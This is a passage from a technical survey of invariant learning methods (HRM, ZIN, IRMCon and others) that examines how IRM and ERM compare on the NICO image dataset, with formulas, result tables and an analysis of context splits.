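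### Heterogeneous risk minimisation

EIIL infers the environments only once. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead alternates between inferring environments and learning invariant features. Its method, HRM, first groups the examples by how the features relate to the label, fitting a separate prediction rule for each group. It then selects the features whose relation to the label is stable across the groups. HRM regroups the examples using the remaining features, whose relation to the label varies, and repeats the cycle.

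They argue that this can help even where environment labels exist, because the labels may be too coarse. In their example, photographs of cats and dogs differ in background (grass or water) and in the photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, while the link between signature and animal reverses from one environment to the other. IRM can therefore reject the signature but not the background, whose link to the animal is the same in both. Each environment mixes a common type of picture with a rare type in which the backgrounds are swapped. Separating the two types would let IRM reject the background as well.

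In one simulation with nine stable features and one unstable feature, the error in the most distant test environment was 0.32 for HRM, 0.39 for IRM with environment labels, 0.69 for ERM and 1.88 for EIIL. HRM's low error depended on repeating its cycle, since stopping after one cycle gave an error of 1.43. On three real datasets (car insurance, income and house prices), HRM had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments.

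HRM selects among given variables, so it doesn't apply directly to pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the same cycle to the features of a neural network. Both versions assume that the unstable features differ more between the hidden sources than the stable ones do.

### One dataset with two explanations

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled inputs and labels cannot reveal which features are invariant, however many examples there are. Their counterexample uses the proportions of Colored MNIST. Two processes generate the data, each with two equally large environments:

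| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
| Colour matches label | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
| Invariant feature | Shape | Colour |

In the first process, shape determines the label with some noise, and the label then determines the colour. In the second, the roles are reversed. Once someone pools the environments, the two datasets have exactly the same distribution:

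| Features that match the label | Share of examples, either process |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. With environment labels, IRM can distinguish them. The general theorem is that, for essentially any pooled distribution, another process produces the same data but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

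Lin and colleagues built an image dataset from the second process, called MCOLOR, and reversed the unstable feature at test. They compared EIIL with IRM, ERM and Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
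| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL fails on MCOLOR for the same reason it succeeds on Colored MNIST. In both, ERM relies on colour and EIIL trains the next model to avoid it. EIIL therefore assumes that whatever ERM learns most readily is spurious. This is plausible when a background dominates the training set, but the pooled data cannot confirm it.

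### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues propose to infer the environments from an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone recorded an example. Their method, ZIN, trains a small network $\rho$ that turns $Z$ into a soft assignment to $K$ environments. It solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho}^{k}(w \circ \Phi) - R_{\rho}^{k}(w_k \circ \Phi)\Big]$$

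Here $R$ is the risk on all the data and $R_\rho^k$ is the contribution of the $k$-th inferred environment. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier $w_k$ would improve on the shared classifier $w$ in that environment. The network $\rho$ is trained to find the split that makes this improvement largest, while the main model is trained to find features that keep it small.

Two conditions on $Z$ decide whether this finds the invariant features $X_v$. With $H$ for the conditional entropy, which is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach, they are:

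1. No split based on $Z$ makes the invariant features unstable: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
2. For every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split exposes it: $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for some $\rho$ and a constant $C > 0$.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for a suitable $\lambda$ and that breaking either one can make the method fail. The proofs cover selecting features from a given list and extend to linear representations, but not to deep networks in general. They also assume that adding more features to a spurious one never reduces its penalty to zero. This assumption excludes a $Z$ that the model can infer from the input, which is the same difficulty as in splitting a dataset by the inputs alone.

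The first condition excludes any $Z$ that is a direct cause or an effect of the label. It also excludes EIIL's approach, which can assign each example to an environment freely based on its label, because some splits of this kind will make even the invariant feature look unstable. Time and place often meet the condition, if they affect the label only through the invariant features.

ZIN performed almost as well as IRM did with true environment labels in a simulation where the reliability of a spurious feature fell from 99.9% to 70% halfway through. In the worst test environment, ZIN's accuracy was 85.4%, IRM's 85.5%, ERM's 57.3% and EIIL's 16.8%.

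The choice of $Z$ mattered on real data too. One task was to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, after the experimenters had made smiling correlate with gender. ZIN received other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender as the environment label reached 75.0%. Another task was to identify land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, while ERM scored 58.3%. Climate carries information about land cover, so it violates the first condition.

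### IRMCon and classes as environments

*Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses class labels as the environments, since every classification dataset has them. IRM compares contexts to find features of the class. The paper's method, IRMCon, swaps these roles to find features of the context, such as grass, which looks the same whether a cow or a horse is standing on it.

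IRMCon trains a context extractor $\phi_t$ to recognise an altered copy of an image among other images of the same class. Since all the candidates share a class, the class itself is no help, and the extractor has to use what distinguishes one picture of a cow from another. For class $e$, the loss is

$$L_e(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in e} \log \frac{\exp\big(\theta\, \phi_t(x)^\top \phi_t(\mathrm{Aug}(x))\big)}{\sum_{x' \in e} \exp\big(\theta\, \phi_t(x)^\top \phi_t(x')\big)}$$

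where $\mathrm{Aug}(x)$ is the altered copy, for instance a flipped one. The number $\theta$ is fixed at 1 and plays the part of IRMv1's dummy classifier. Training minimises the sum over classes of $L_e$ plus $\lambda$ times the absolute derivative of $L_e$ with respect to $\theta$, with both terms divided by the size of the class. The penalty is meant to remove any remaining class information from the context features.

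A second model then tries to predict the class from the context features alone, and the final classifier trains on reweighted images. If the context model has loss $\ell_t$ on an image and the final classifier has loss $\ell_c$, the image's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{\ell_t}{\ell_c + \ell_t}$$

Suppose $\ell_c$ is 0.5. If the context model gives a cow on grass a 99% chance of being a cow, that image gets a weight of about 0.02. If it gives a cow on sand only a 1% chance, that image gets a weight of about 0.90. The reweighted data are thus closer to a set in which every class appears equally often in every context. The method uses IRM only to find the context, and trains the final classifier without an invariance penalty.

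Qi and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which most training images of a class share one context. Their Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, and the colours are evenly mixed at test instead of reversed. Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each type of object with an image distortion such as blur. BAR (Biased Action Recognition) contains photographs of six actions, each usually in a typical place. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

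| Dataset | Training images with the usual context | ERM | LfF | IRMCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.9% | 20.4 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| | 99.8% | 26.4 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| | 99.5% | 42.9 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| | 99.0% | 59.2 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| | 98.0% | 72.5 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| | 95.0% | 85.7 | 86.8 | 92.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.7 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| | 99.0% | 25.8 | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| | 98.0% | 28.7 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
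| | 95.0% | 39.9 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| BAR | 99.0% | 52.9 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
| | 95.0% | 65.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 |

IRMCon's advantage over ERM was very large on the artificial digits but less than three points on BAR, the only set of natural photographs among the three, where LfF did worse than ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, another method, which augments learned features, came within about a point of IRMCon in three of the four settings. To find enough images with unusual contexts for each mini-batch, Qi and colleagues sampled using LfF's biased model, which is not part of IRMCon. For all methods, they chose the model that did best on a fifth of the unbiased test set, which is a form of oracle selection.

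They also trained on PACS, the dataset of four visual styles, without starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They suspected that pre-training gives away the test data, since a pre-trained ERM model had reached 98% on the photographs. From scratch, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | Uses style labels | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
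| IRM | Yes | 31.1 | 38.7 | did not converge | 44.4 |
| ERM | No | 40.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 58.9 |
| IRMCon | No | 40.9 | 56.0 | 64.9 | 61.1 |

Even when trained with the style labels, IRM scored 9 to 16 points below ERM. It failed to converge on photographs, which suggests that optimisation was part of the problem, and IRMv1 is known to need well-learnt features before its penalty takes effect. IRMCon beat ERM by 1.4 points on average, with standard deviations of up to 2.9 points on individual styles.

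The approach fails when a context belongs to only one class. In BAR, pools appear almost only with divers, so comparing classes cannot show that the pool is context. Qi and colleagues consider this a flaw in the dataset that only outside knowledge could fix. They did not test IRMCon on NICO. *Equivariance and Invariance Inductive Bias for Learning from Insufficient Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes NICO among its tests of a related method that applies IRM within each class.

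### Comparisons with ERM in 2026

Recent comparisons favour inferred environments over ERM when useful side information is available. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, ran ERM, EIIL and ZIN beside their own method, ECTR. It enforces invariance while giving extra weight to difficult examples within each environment, and it can infer the environments from side information as ZIN does. The table gives the worst-case result for each task except land cover, where it gives the accuracy in Africa:

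| Method | House prices (squared error) | CelebA (%) | Land cover (%) | Income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.64 | 47.1 | 58.4 | 78.5 |
| EIIL | 0.93 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 69.9 |
| ZIN | 0.52 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 78.7 |
| ECTR, inferred environments | 0.46 | 71.2 | 63.8 | 81.2 |
| IRM, given environments | 0.66 | 72.2 | – | 78.8 |

EIIL is clearly worse than ERM on house prices and income, where nothing ensures that the reference model has learnt a spurious feature. ZIN and ECTR do better, though not always because of the environments. Shuffling the side information raised ECTR's average error on house prices from 0.41 to 0.51. On the income data, shuffling made almost no difference and random environments worked about as well as the true ones, so ECTR's lead there must come from something else, perhaps the reweighting.

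EIIL's advantage on Waterbirds also depends on the baseline. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which ERM's worst-group accuracy is 74.9%, so EIIL's 78.7% is a gain of 4 points instead of the original 18. ProME's own method infers two environments from how well the network's current features support each example's label, then trains with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. Afterwards it refits the last layer on validation data with known groups, so it still needs some group labels. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, but refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM network in a similar way had already given 92.9%.

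An ablation on the same dataset measured accuracy before and after the refit. Before the refit, the invariance penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 78.9%. After the refit, the model trained with the penalties scored 90.3% and the one trained without them scored 90.7%.

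## NICO and what has been measured on it

NICO contains nearly 25,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled with its object and context. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) introduced the dataset because existing collections gave researchers no explicit way to control how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures. The name stands for "Non-I.I.D. Image dataset with Contexts". Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution.

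### Classes and contexts

NICO has 10 classes of animals and 9 of vehicles, with about 1,300 pictures per class. Each class has 9 or 10 contexts, which makes 188 pairs of class and context. Many contexts are backgrounds, as in a cat on snow or an aeroplane at sunrise. Others are attributes or actions of the object, as in white bears, climbing monkeys and double-decker buses.

To choose the contexts, He and colleagues looked for tags that often accompany each class in a large public photo collection. They dropped tags that occurred with only a few classes and selected the rest by hand. They then searched Google and Bing images for each pair of class and context and kept the pictures that showed both correctly. They did not require the object to be in the centre, so the pictures are less tidy than ImageNet's.

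The contexts overlap unevenly between classes. Snow and grass each occur with nine of the ten animals, but only elephants appear in a circus and only cows are "spotted". NICO++, a larger successor from 2022, has a set of contexts that all its classes share.

### Four kinds of bias

NICO has no fixed division into training and test data. Researchers make their own by selecting pictures according to context, and He and colleagues describe four ways to do it:

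- **Minimum bias:** A random split ignores the contexts, so training and test data are nearly alike.
- **Proportional bias:** Every context appears in both training and test data, but in different proportions. Most dogs might be on grass in training and on snow at test.
- **Compositional bias:** Some contexts of a class appear only at test.
- **Adversarial bias:** A context that is new for one class at test belonged to other classes in training. If the training data show cats on snow but no dogs on snow, snow becomes evidence against a dog, and the test then includes dogs on snow.

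He and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch under the first three kinds of bias and a combination of two of them. The table gives its test accuracy in per cent, from the mildest to the most severe version of each:

| Bias | Classes | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Animals | – | 49.6 |
| Minimum | Vehicles | – | 63.0 |
| Proportional | Animals | The main training context goes from common to rare at test | 43.2 to 37.2 |
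| Compositional | Vehicles | Contexts seen in training fall from 7 to 3 | 44.0 to 40.6 |
| Proportional and compositional | Vehicles | All test contexts are new, and one context increasingly dominates training | 37.1 to 33.7 |

The amount of training data is the same within each row but may differ between rows, so the rows are hard to compare.

He and colleagues also introduced an index of how far the training and test pictures of a class $C$ differ. With $g$ for the features that a fixed network extracts, it is

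$$\mathrm{NI}(C) = \left\| \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})} - \overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma(g(X^C))} \right\|_2$$

The bars denote averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all pictures of the class. In these experiments the index was about 3.9 under minimum bias and between 4.4 and 4.9 in the combined setting. For adversarial bias, He and colleagues report no accuracies, only the index, which rises with the number of misleading contexts.

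The paper that introduced NICO did not test IRM. It proposed a method called CNBB, which reweights the pictures in each batch to make the network's features less correlated with one another. CNBB beat the plain network by an average of 0.3 points under minimum bias and 1.5 points in the combined setting. These gains are very small even though CNBB was designed alongside the dataset, which helps in judging gaps of about a point between IRM and ERM.

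### Ten animals with skewed contexts

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, published the comparison in which IRM scored slightly below ordinary training. They used the ten animal classes and combined several kinds of bias. For each animal, seven contexts appear in training and three only at test. The seven follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few contexts supply most of the pictures. If $w$ numbers the contexts from 0 to 6, each contributes a share of its available pictures equal to

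$$0.02^{\,w/6}$$

The first context therefore contributes all of its pictures, the second 52%, the third 27% and the last only 2%. Wang and colleagues also chose the contexts so that each animal has a different one in first place. Five of the ten animals show how misleading this makes the background:

| Animal | Main training context | Contexts that appear only at test |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | On grass | At home, in street, on snow |
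| Cat | On snow | In water, on grass, on tree |
| Bear | In forest | On ground, on tree, white |
| Bird | On ground | In water, in cage, on shoulder |
| Rat | At home | Lying, on snow, running |

A network that has learnt to associate grass with dogs and snow with cats is then tested on cats on grass and dogs on snow, combinations that were absent from its training data. This is close to what He et al. call adversarial bias.

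To make IRM's environments, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pictures by context label and cut the sorted list into equal parts, four by default, so each environment was a group of contexts. They also ran each method without these labels.

The comparison includes two methods related to IRM. REx is the family to which V-REx belongs. Unshuffle trains a separate classifier for each environment and penalises differences between the classifiers' weights. Wang and colleagues trained every method on two networks: ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, and T2T-ViT7, a small transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

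| Method | Context labels | ResNet-18, validation | ResNet-18, test | T2T-ViT7, validation | T2T-ViT7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 43.77 | 42.61 | 36.23 | 35.62 |
| IRM | Yes | 40.62 | 41.46 | 36.46 | 34.38 |
| IRM | No | 40.54 | 41.23 | 33.76 | 33.77 |
| REx | Yes | 41.00 | 41.15 | 36.23 | 33.46 |
| REx | No | 40.85 | 41.52 | 35.62 | 34.00 |
| Unshuffle | Yes | 43.15 | 43.00 | 37.38 | 36.00 |
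| Unshuffle | No | 41.69 | 41.61 | 33.62 | 32.92 |
| CaaM | Yes | 45.46 | 45.77 | 38.08 | 37.54 |
| CaaM | No | 46.38 | 46.62 | 38.00 | 37.61 |

IRM scores below ERM in all four test comparisons, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. REx scores below ERM by similar amounts, so the deficit does not seem specific to IRM's gradient penalty. Context labels improved IRM's test accuracy by only 0.2 points on ResNet-18 and 0.6 points on the transformer. Either the environments contained little useful information for IRM, or IRM failed to use it. Wang and colleagues blame merging contexts into larger groups, which they argue makes the methods discard useful features such as a bird's wings.

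The table gives no error bars, but they can be roughly estimated from the size of the test set. According to the appendix to *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, the test set has 6,500 pictures, with 50 for each context seen in training and 100 for each new one. That cannot be quite right, because the original NICO has only 50 pictures each of rats lying, running and on snow. Nearly all the NICO scores are multiples of 1/1,300, allowing for rounding, which suggests a test set of 1,300 pictures. Ten pictures per familiar context and twenty per new one would give exactly that number.

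With 1,300 test pictures, the gap between ERM and IRM with labels on ResNet-18 is 15 pictures. Suppose that exactly one of the two networks is right on $N$ pictures. Two equally good networks would then typically differ by about $\sqrt{N}$. For 15 to be twice as large as that, $N$ could be at most 56, and two networks that are each wrong more than half the time almost certainly disagree more often. The test gap is therefore probably within the noise. (With 6,500 pictures it would be 75 pictures and the limit about 1,400, so chance would be a less obvious explanation.)

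The validation gap on ResNet-18 is larger, at 3.2 points or 41 pictures. It is harder to explain by the choice of pictures, although training the same network from another random start could also shift the result. On the transformer, IRM with labels was slightly ahead of ERM in validation. The four test comparisons agree in direction, but they share the same pictures and some baselines, so they are weaker evidence than four independent experiments.

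CaaM, the paper's own method, has the best results in the table and also relies on invariance. Its attention mechanism separates the features into two complementary sets, one meant for the object and one for the context. CaaM uses the context features to divide the training data into new environments, much as EIIL uses a reference model's errors, and trains the object features to work equally well in all of them. The division step uses IRMv1's gradient penalty with $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, while the training step uses Unshuffle's penalty on the weights. With ResNet-18, CaaM scored higher without the context labels than with them. Its lead of three to four points over ERM suggests that invariance can help on NICO if the environments are good enough, though the attention mechanism may account for part of the lead.

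### Animals against vehicles

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues found no deficit for IRM on NICO, but they set a very different task. The model only has to decide whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. They used four contexts that occur with both (forest, grass, snow and beach) and built environments modelled on Colored MNIST. The table gives the number of pictures for each single context, so "400" under forest or grass means 400 in the forest and another 400 on grass:

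| Environment | Animals, forest or grass | Animals, snow or beach | Vehicles, forest or grass | Vehicles, snow or beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 400 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Second training environment | 390 | 20 | 20 | 390 |
| Validation set | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Test set | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

A model that predicts "animal" for forest and grass and "vehicle" for snow and beach would classify 97.6% of the pictures correctly in the first training environment and 95.1% in the second, but only 10% at test. Each environment is a mixture of all four contexts, so the two training environments differ only in how reliably the background predicts the class, a kind of difference that IRM can in principle use.

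However, the reliability of the background varies by only 2.4 points between the training environments, compared with 10 points for colour in Colored MNIST. For a model that uses only the background, with the best logit for the pooled data (3.27), the derivatives in IRMv1's penalty are about −0.040 and +0.040. For colour in Colored MNIST, they are ±0.087. The penalty squares these derivatives, so it is only about a fifth as large on NICO. The NICO penalty also has to be estimated from only 3,280 training pictures.

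For each method, Ye and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of settings and kept the model that did best on the validation set. They repeated this search twice with new settings, initial weights and data splits, then averaged the results of the three selected models. For IRM, the search covered penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000 and warm-ups of 1 to 10,000 steps. All methods used ResNet-18. On the other photographic datasets, the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, but on NICO it was trained from scratch because ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles.

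These are the results for six of the 16 methods, in per cent accuracy with standard errors:

| Method | NICO test accuracy |
|---|---|
| RSC | 74.3 ± 1.9 |
| IRM | 73.3 ± 2.1 |
| ERM | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
| MLDG | 66.6 ± 2.4 |

IRM came second and ERM fifth, but the order means little because the gap between them is only 1.2 points, or about five of the 400 test pictures, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. RSC, which suppresses the features that a network relies on most during training, was the only method to beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and with 15 methods compared with ERM, one such result could easily be luck.

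### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues designed OoD-Bench to test whether methods respond differently to two kinds of change between training and test data. In correlation shift, features present in both sets change in how they relate to the label. For example, beaches might mostly show vehicles in training and mostly show animals at test. In diversity shift, some features appear in only one of the two sets, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches.

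Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the test data. Ye and colleagues consider only features $z$ that do not determine the label, and divide them into a set $\mathcal{S}$ that occurs in just one of the two distributions and a set $\mathcal{T}$ that occurs in both:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{z : p(z)\,q(z) = 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{z : p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0\}$$

The two shifts are then

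$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\ \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. The definitions assume that each label is equally common in training and test.

It is easy to apply the formulas to the NICO task if $z$ records nothing but the context. All four contexts are equally common in training and at test, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0 and the square root is 0.25 for each. In the forest, the share of animals falls from 96.3% of the pooled training pictures to 10% at test, a change of 0.863, and the share of vehicles rises by the same amount. The other contexts change equally, so

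$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25 \times (0.863 + 0.863) = 0.863$$

Real pictures do not come with such a tidy $z$. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to guess which environment a picture came from, given the picture and its label. They estimate the distribution of the network's features in each environment and calculate the integrals by random sampling. The results, with standard errors, include:

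| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |

NICO's correlation shift is less than half that of Colored MNIST, even though the background in the NICO task is more misleading by design (the same calculation for colour gives 0.75). This is probably because a network can identify a digit's colour without error, whereas beaches and forests vary from picture to picture and are harder to recognise. That variety may also explain the small diversity shift, since a few hundred test pictures will contain some scenery unlike anything in training.

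These values describe this particular split, and another selection of pictures from NICO would give different ones. If $z$ again records only the context, $D_{\text{div}}$ is about 0.05 for the split of Wang and colleagues. It is this small even though three contexts of every animal are new at test, because 23 of those 30 combinations of animal and context involve a context that appears with some other animal in training. Only about 11% of the test pictures show a context that is absent from training altogether, such as a monkey climbing or a sheep at sunset. In terms of context labels, correlation shift therefore dominates both tests, and IRM was designed for this kind of shift.

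### Comparing the two results

The accuracies in OoD-Bench are about 30 points higher, mainly because there are two classes instead of ten. Guessing scores 50% in one test and 10% in the other, and telling an animal from a vehicle is easier than telling a sheep from a cow. One way to allow for the number of classes is to ask how far each method gets from guessing to a perfect score:

| | Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Ye and colleagues |
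|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten animals | Animal or vehicle |
| Contexts | 10 per animal, 3 of them only at test | The same 4 for both classes |
| IRM's environments | Groups of contexts | Two mixtures of all contexts |
| Tuning | No search described for IRM | Three searches of 20 settings |
| ERM, test accuracy | 42.6% | 72.1% |
| IRM, test accuracy | 41.5% | 73.3% |
| ERM, progress from guessing to perfect | 36% | 44% |
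| IRM, progress from guessing to perfect | 35% | 47% |

On this scale the two tests are not so far apart, and in both of them the methods are nearly level.

"Weaker on NICO" is therefore a fair description of one table, but it does not establish that IRM is worse than ordinary training on this kind of data. There is much stronger evidence that IRM has no large advantage. In OoD-Bench, IRM beat ERM by 30 points on Colored MNIST, and a gain of that size on NICO would have been obvious. A gain or loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed in either study.

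The tuning also limits what can be concluded from each result. Ye and colleagues' search included penalty weights so low that IRM is almost the same as ERM (about one draw in six was below 1). If a strong penalty had harmed validation performance, the search could have selected a weaker one. Their result is therefore good evidence about carefully tuned IRM, but it could hide the damage done by a badly chosen penalty. Wang and colleagues may have measured some of that damage, since the settings that suit IRM vary greatly from task to task.

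They also compared the methods on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes, after grouping pictures by texture to stand in for context. Averaged over these groups, ResNet-18 reached 94.40% with ERM and 94.41% with IRM, again no real difference. The same was true on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers tend to mislabel, where it reached 33.67% with ERM and 33.52% with IRM.

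### A much larger deficit and other splits

One study found IRM far behind. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *DecAug*, proposed a method that separates features of the object from features of the context and perturbs the latter during training. They tested it on NICO's animals and vehicles separately, with contexts at test that did not appear in training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

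| Method | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.87 | 74.52 |
| IRM | 59.17 | 62.00 |
| REx | 74.31 | 66.20 |
| CNBB | 78.16 | 77.39 |
| DecAug | 85.23 | 80.12 |

IRM scores 17 points below ERM on animals and 13 points below on vehicles. Bai and colleagues suggest that diversity shift is the reason. They also argue, from their results on PACS, that strong penalties remove every unstable feature, and that in realistic pictures even an object's shape can be unstable.

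These figures deserve less weight than those in OoD-Bench. They have no error bars, and the results for another method, DANN, differ by 11 to 14 points between the table and the text. The accuracies are also surprisingly high for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In *EiHi Net*, Wei, Yuan and Chen (2022) trained the same kind of network from scratch on the ten animals. It reached only 28.6% when two of the ten contexts were new at test, and 41.0% when all contexts were mixed. The task or the training must have differed in some important way. *DecAug* shares five authors with OoD-Bench, in which IRM matched ERM after a full search over settings.

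Wei and colleagues did not test IRM, but their results show how much a score on NICO depends on choices unrelated to invariance. Replacing ResNet-18 with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, raised accuracy with two new contexts from 28.6% to 48.7%. Making one training context five times as common as each of the others then lowered it to 37.8%. Both changes are many times larger than the gap between IRM and ERM in either of the two main studies, so scores from different papers cannot be combined into a ranking.

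Wei and colleagues also quote average NICO results from the paper on StableNet, a method that reweights training pictures to make features less correlated. StableNet scored 59.8%, RSC 57.6% and an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-18 51.7%. They list no result for IRM, but the comparison suggests that some methods can beat ordinary training on NICO by several points.

Researchers still use NICO, but not always with its context labels. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) wanted the animals' backgrounds to differ between the training and test pictures. They found that few of the context categories represent distinct environments, so they split the pictures by colour instead.

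## Problems with using NICO's contexts as environments

With ResNet-18, context labels added only 0.2 points to IRM's test accuracy on NICO. "Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition", which introduced CaaM, attributes the problem to the fact that many of the animals never appear in many of the contexts. Another explanation, which would apply even if every animal appeared in every context, is that IRM's invariance condition allows a model to rely on the background when each environment has its own.

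### Missing combinations and merged contexts

He et al. chose NICO's contexts separately for each class, so the classes share only some of them. The ten-animal training set used to test CaaM has 27 contexts, but only 70 of the 270 possible pairs of animal and context occur. No context contains all ten animals, and 14 contexts, including "flying" and "in circus", contain only one kind of animal.

Some gaps are unavoidable, and *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* gives the example of fish in the sky. Such gaps violate positivity, the assumption in causal inference that every class has some chance of appearing in every context. For CaaM, the paper therefore merges the contexts into a few larger splits so that each can include all the classes.

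They argue that merging contexts causes a new problem they call over-adjustment. One of their splits combines sky and grass. All the birds in the sky spread their wings, so the split is correlated with spread wings as well as scenery. A method that removes every feature correlated with the split may discard wings, one of the best signs of a bird.

Their formal argument starts from the adjustment formula of causal inference. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ the label and $T$ the set of splits:

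$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{t \in T} P(Y \mid X, t)\,P(t), \qquad P(t) = \frac{1}{|T|}$$

The left-hand side is the effect of the picture's content on the label once the influence of context is gone. The right-hand side makes a prediction within each split and averages the results. Now let $s$ be the context and $m$ a part of the object, such as a wing. If the splits differ only in context, the formula becomes

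$$\sum_{s}\sum_{m} P(Y \mid X, s, m)\,P(m \mid X)\,P(s)$$

If the splits also differ in the object part $m$, such as a wing, then whether there is a wing depends on the split $s$ as well as the picture $X$, and $P(m \mid X, s)$ replaces $P(m \mid X)$. Adjusting for the split then interferes with the path from picture to wing to label.

This explains why a split that carries information about wings is a poor choice, but it does not prove that IRM discards wings. Birds are the only winged animals among the ten, so a picture with spread wings shows a bird in every split where such pictures occur. But the chance that a picture without spread wings shows a bird can vary between splits. Suppose birds make up a tenth of the pictures in two splits, and 90% of them spread their wings in one split and 10% in the other. A picture without spread wings then has a 1.1% chance of showing a bird in the first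 split and a 9.1% chance in the second. IRM would reject a model that recognised birds only by their spread wings, but not one that also recognised them with folded wings.

The direct evidence for over-adjustment is a set of heat maps of network attention from Unshuffle, a relative of IRM. In some of them, the network trained on merged contexts does not attend to the wing. A measurement on ImageNet-9 suggests the opposite. With a convolutional network, 69.7% of the attention area fell inside the box around the object under ordinary training, and 73.6% under Unshuffle with context splits. Comparing the splits therefore drew attention towards the object on average, though the network may still have stopped attending to particular parts of it.

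### The number of splits

CaaM's developers also varied the number of splits on NICO. The accuracy of IRM, REx and Unshuffle stayed fairly steady with two, three or four splits but dropped sharply when every context became its own split. The developers attribute the drop to missing combinations.

That is plausible, because in an environment that contains only flying birds, the best classifier predicts "bird" for every picture, so the environment doesn't help distinguish birds from other animals. The finest division also makes some environments very small. The long-tailed sampling keeps only 14% of the flying birds, or roughly 20 pictures if that context is of average size, and a gradient penalty estimated from those is mostly noise.

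The test offers less support for over-adjustment. Results with two splits and with four differed little, though one might expect two to do worse if coarse splits destroyed useful features. CaaM itself, trained with splits made from the context labels, scored 44.9% with two splits, 45.8% with four and 45.7% with eight.

### Splits learned during training

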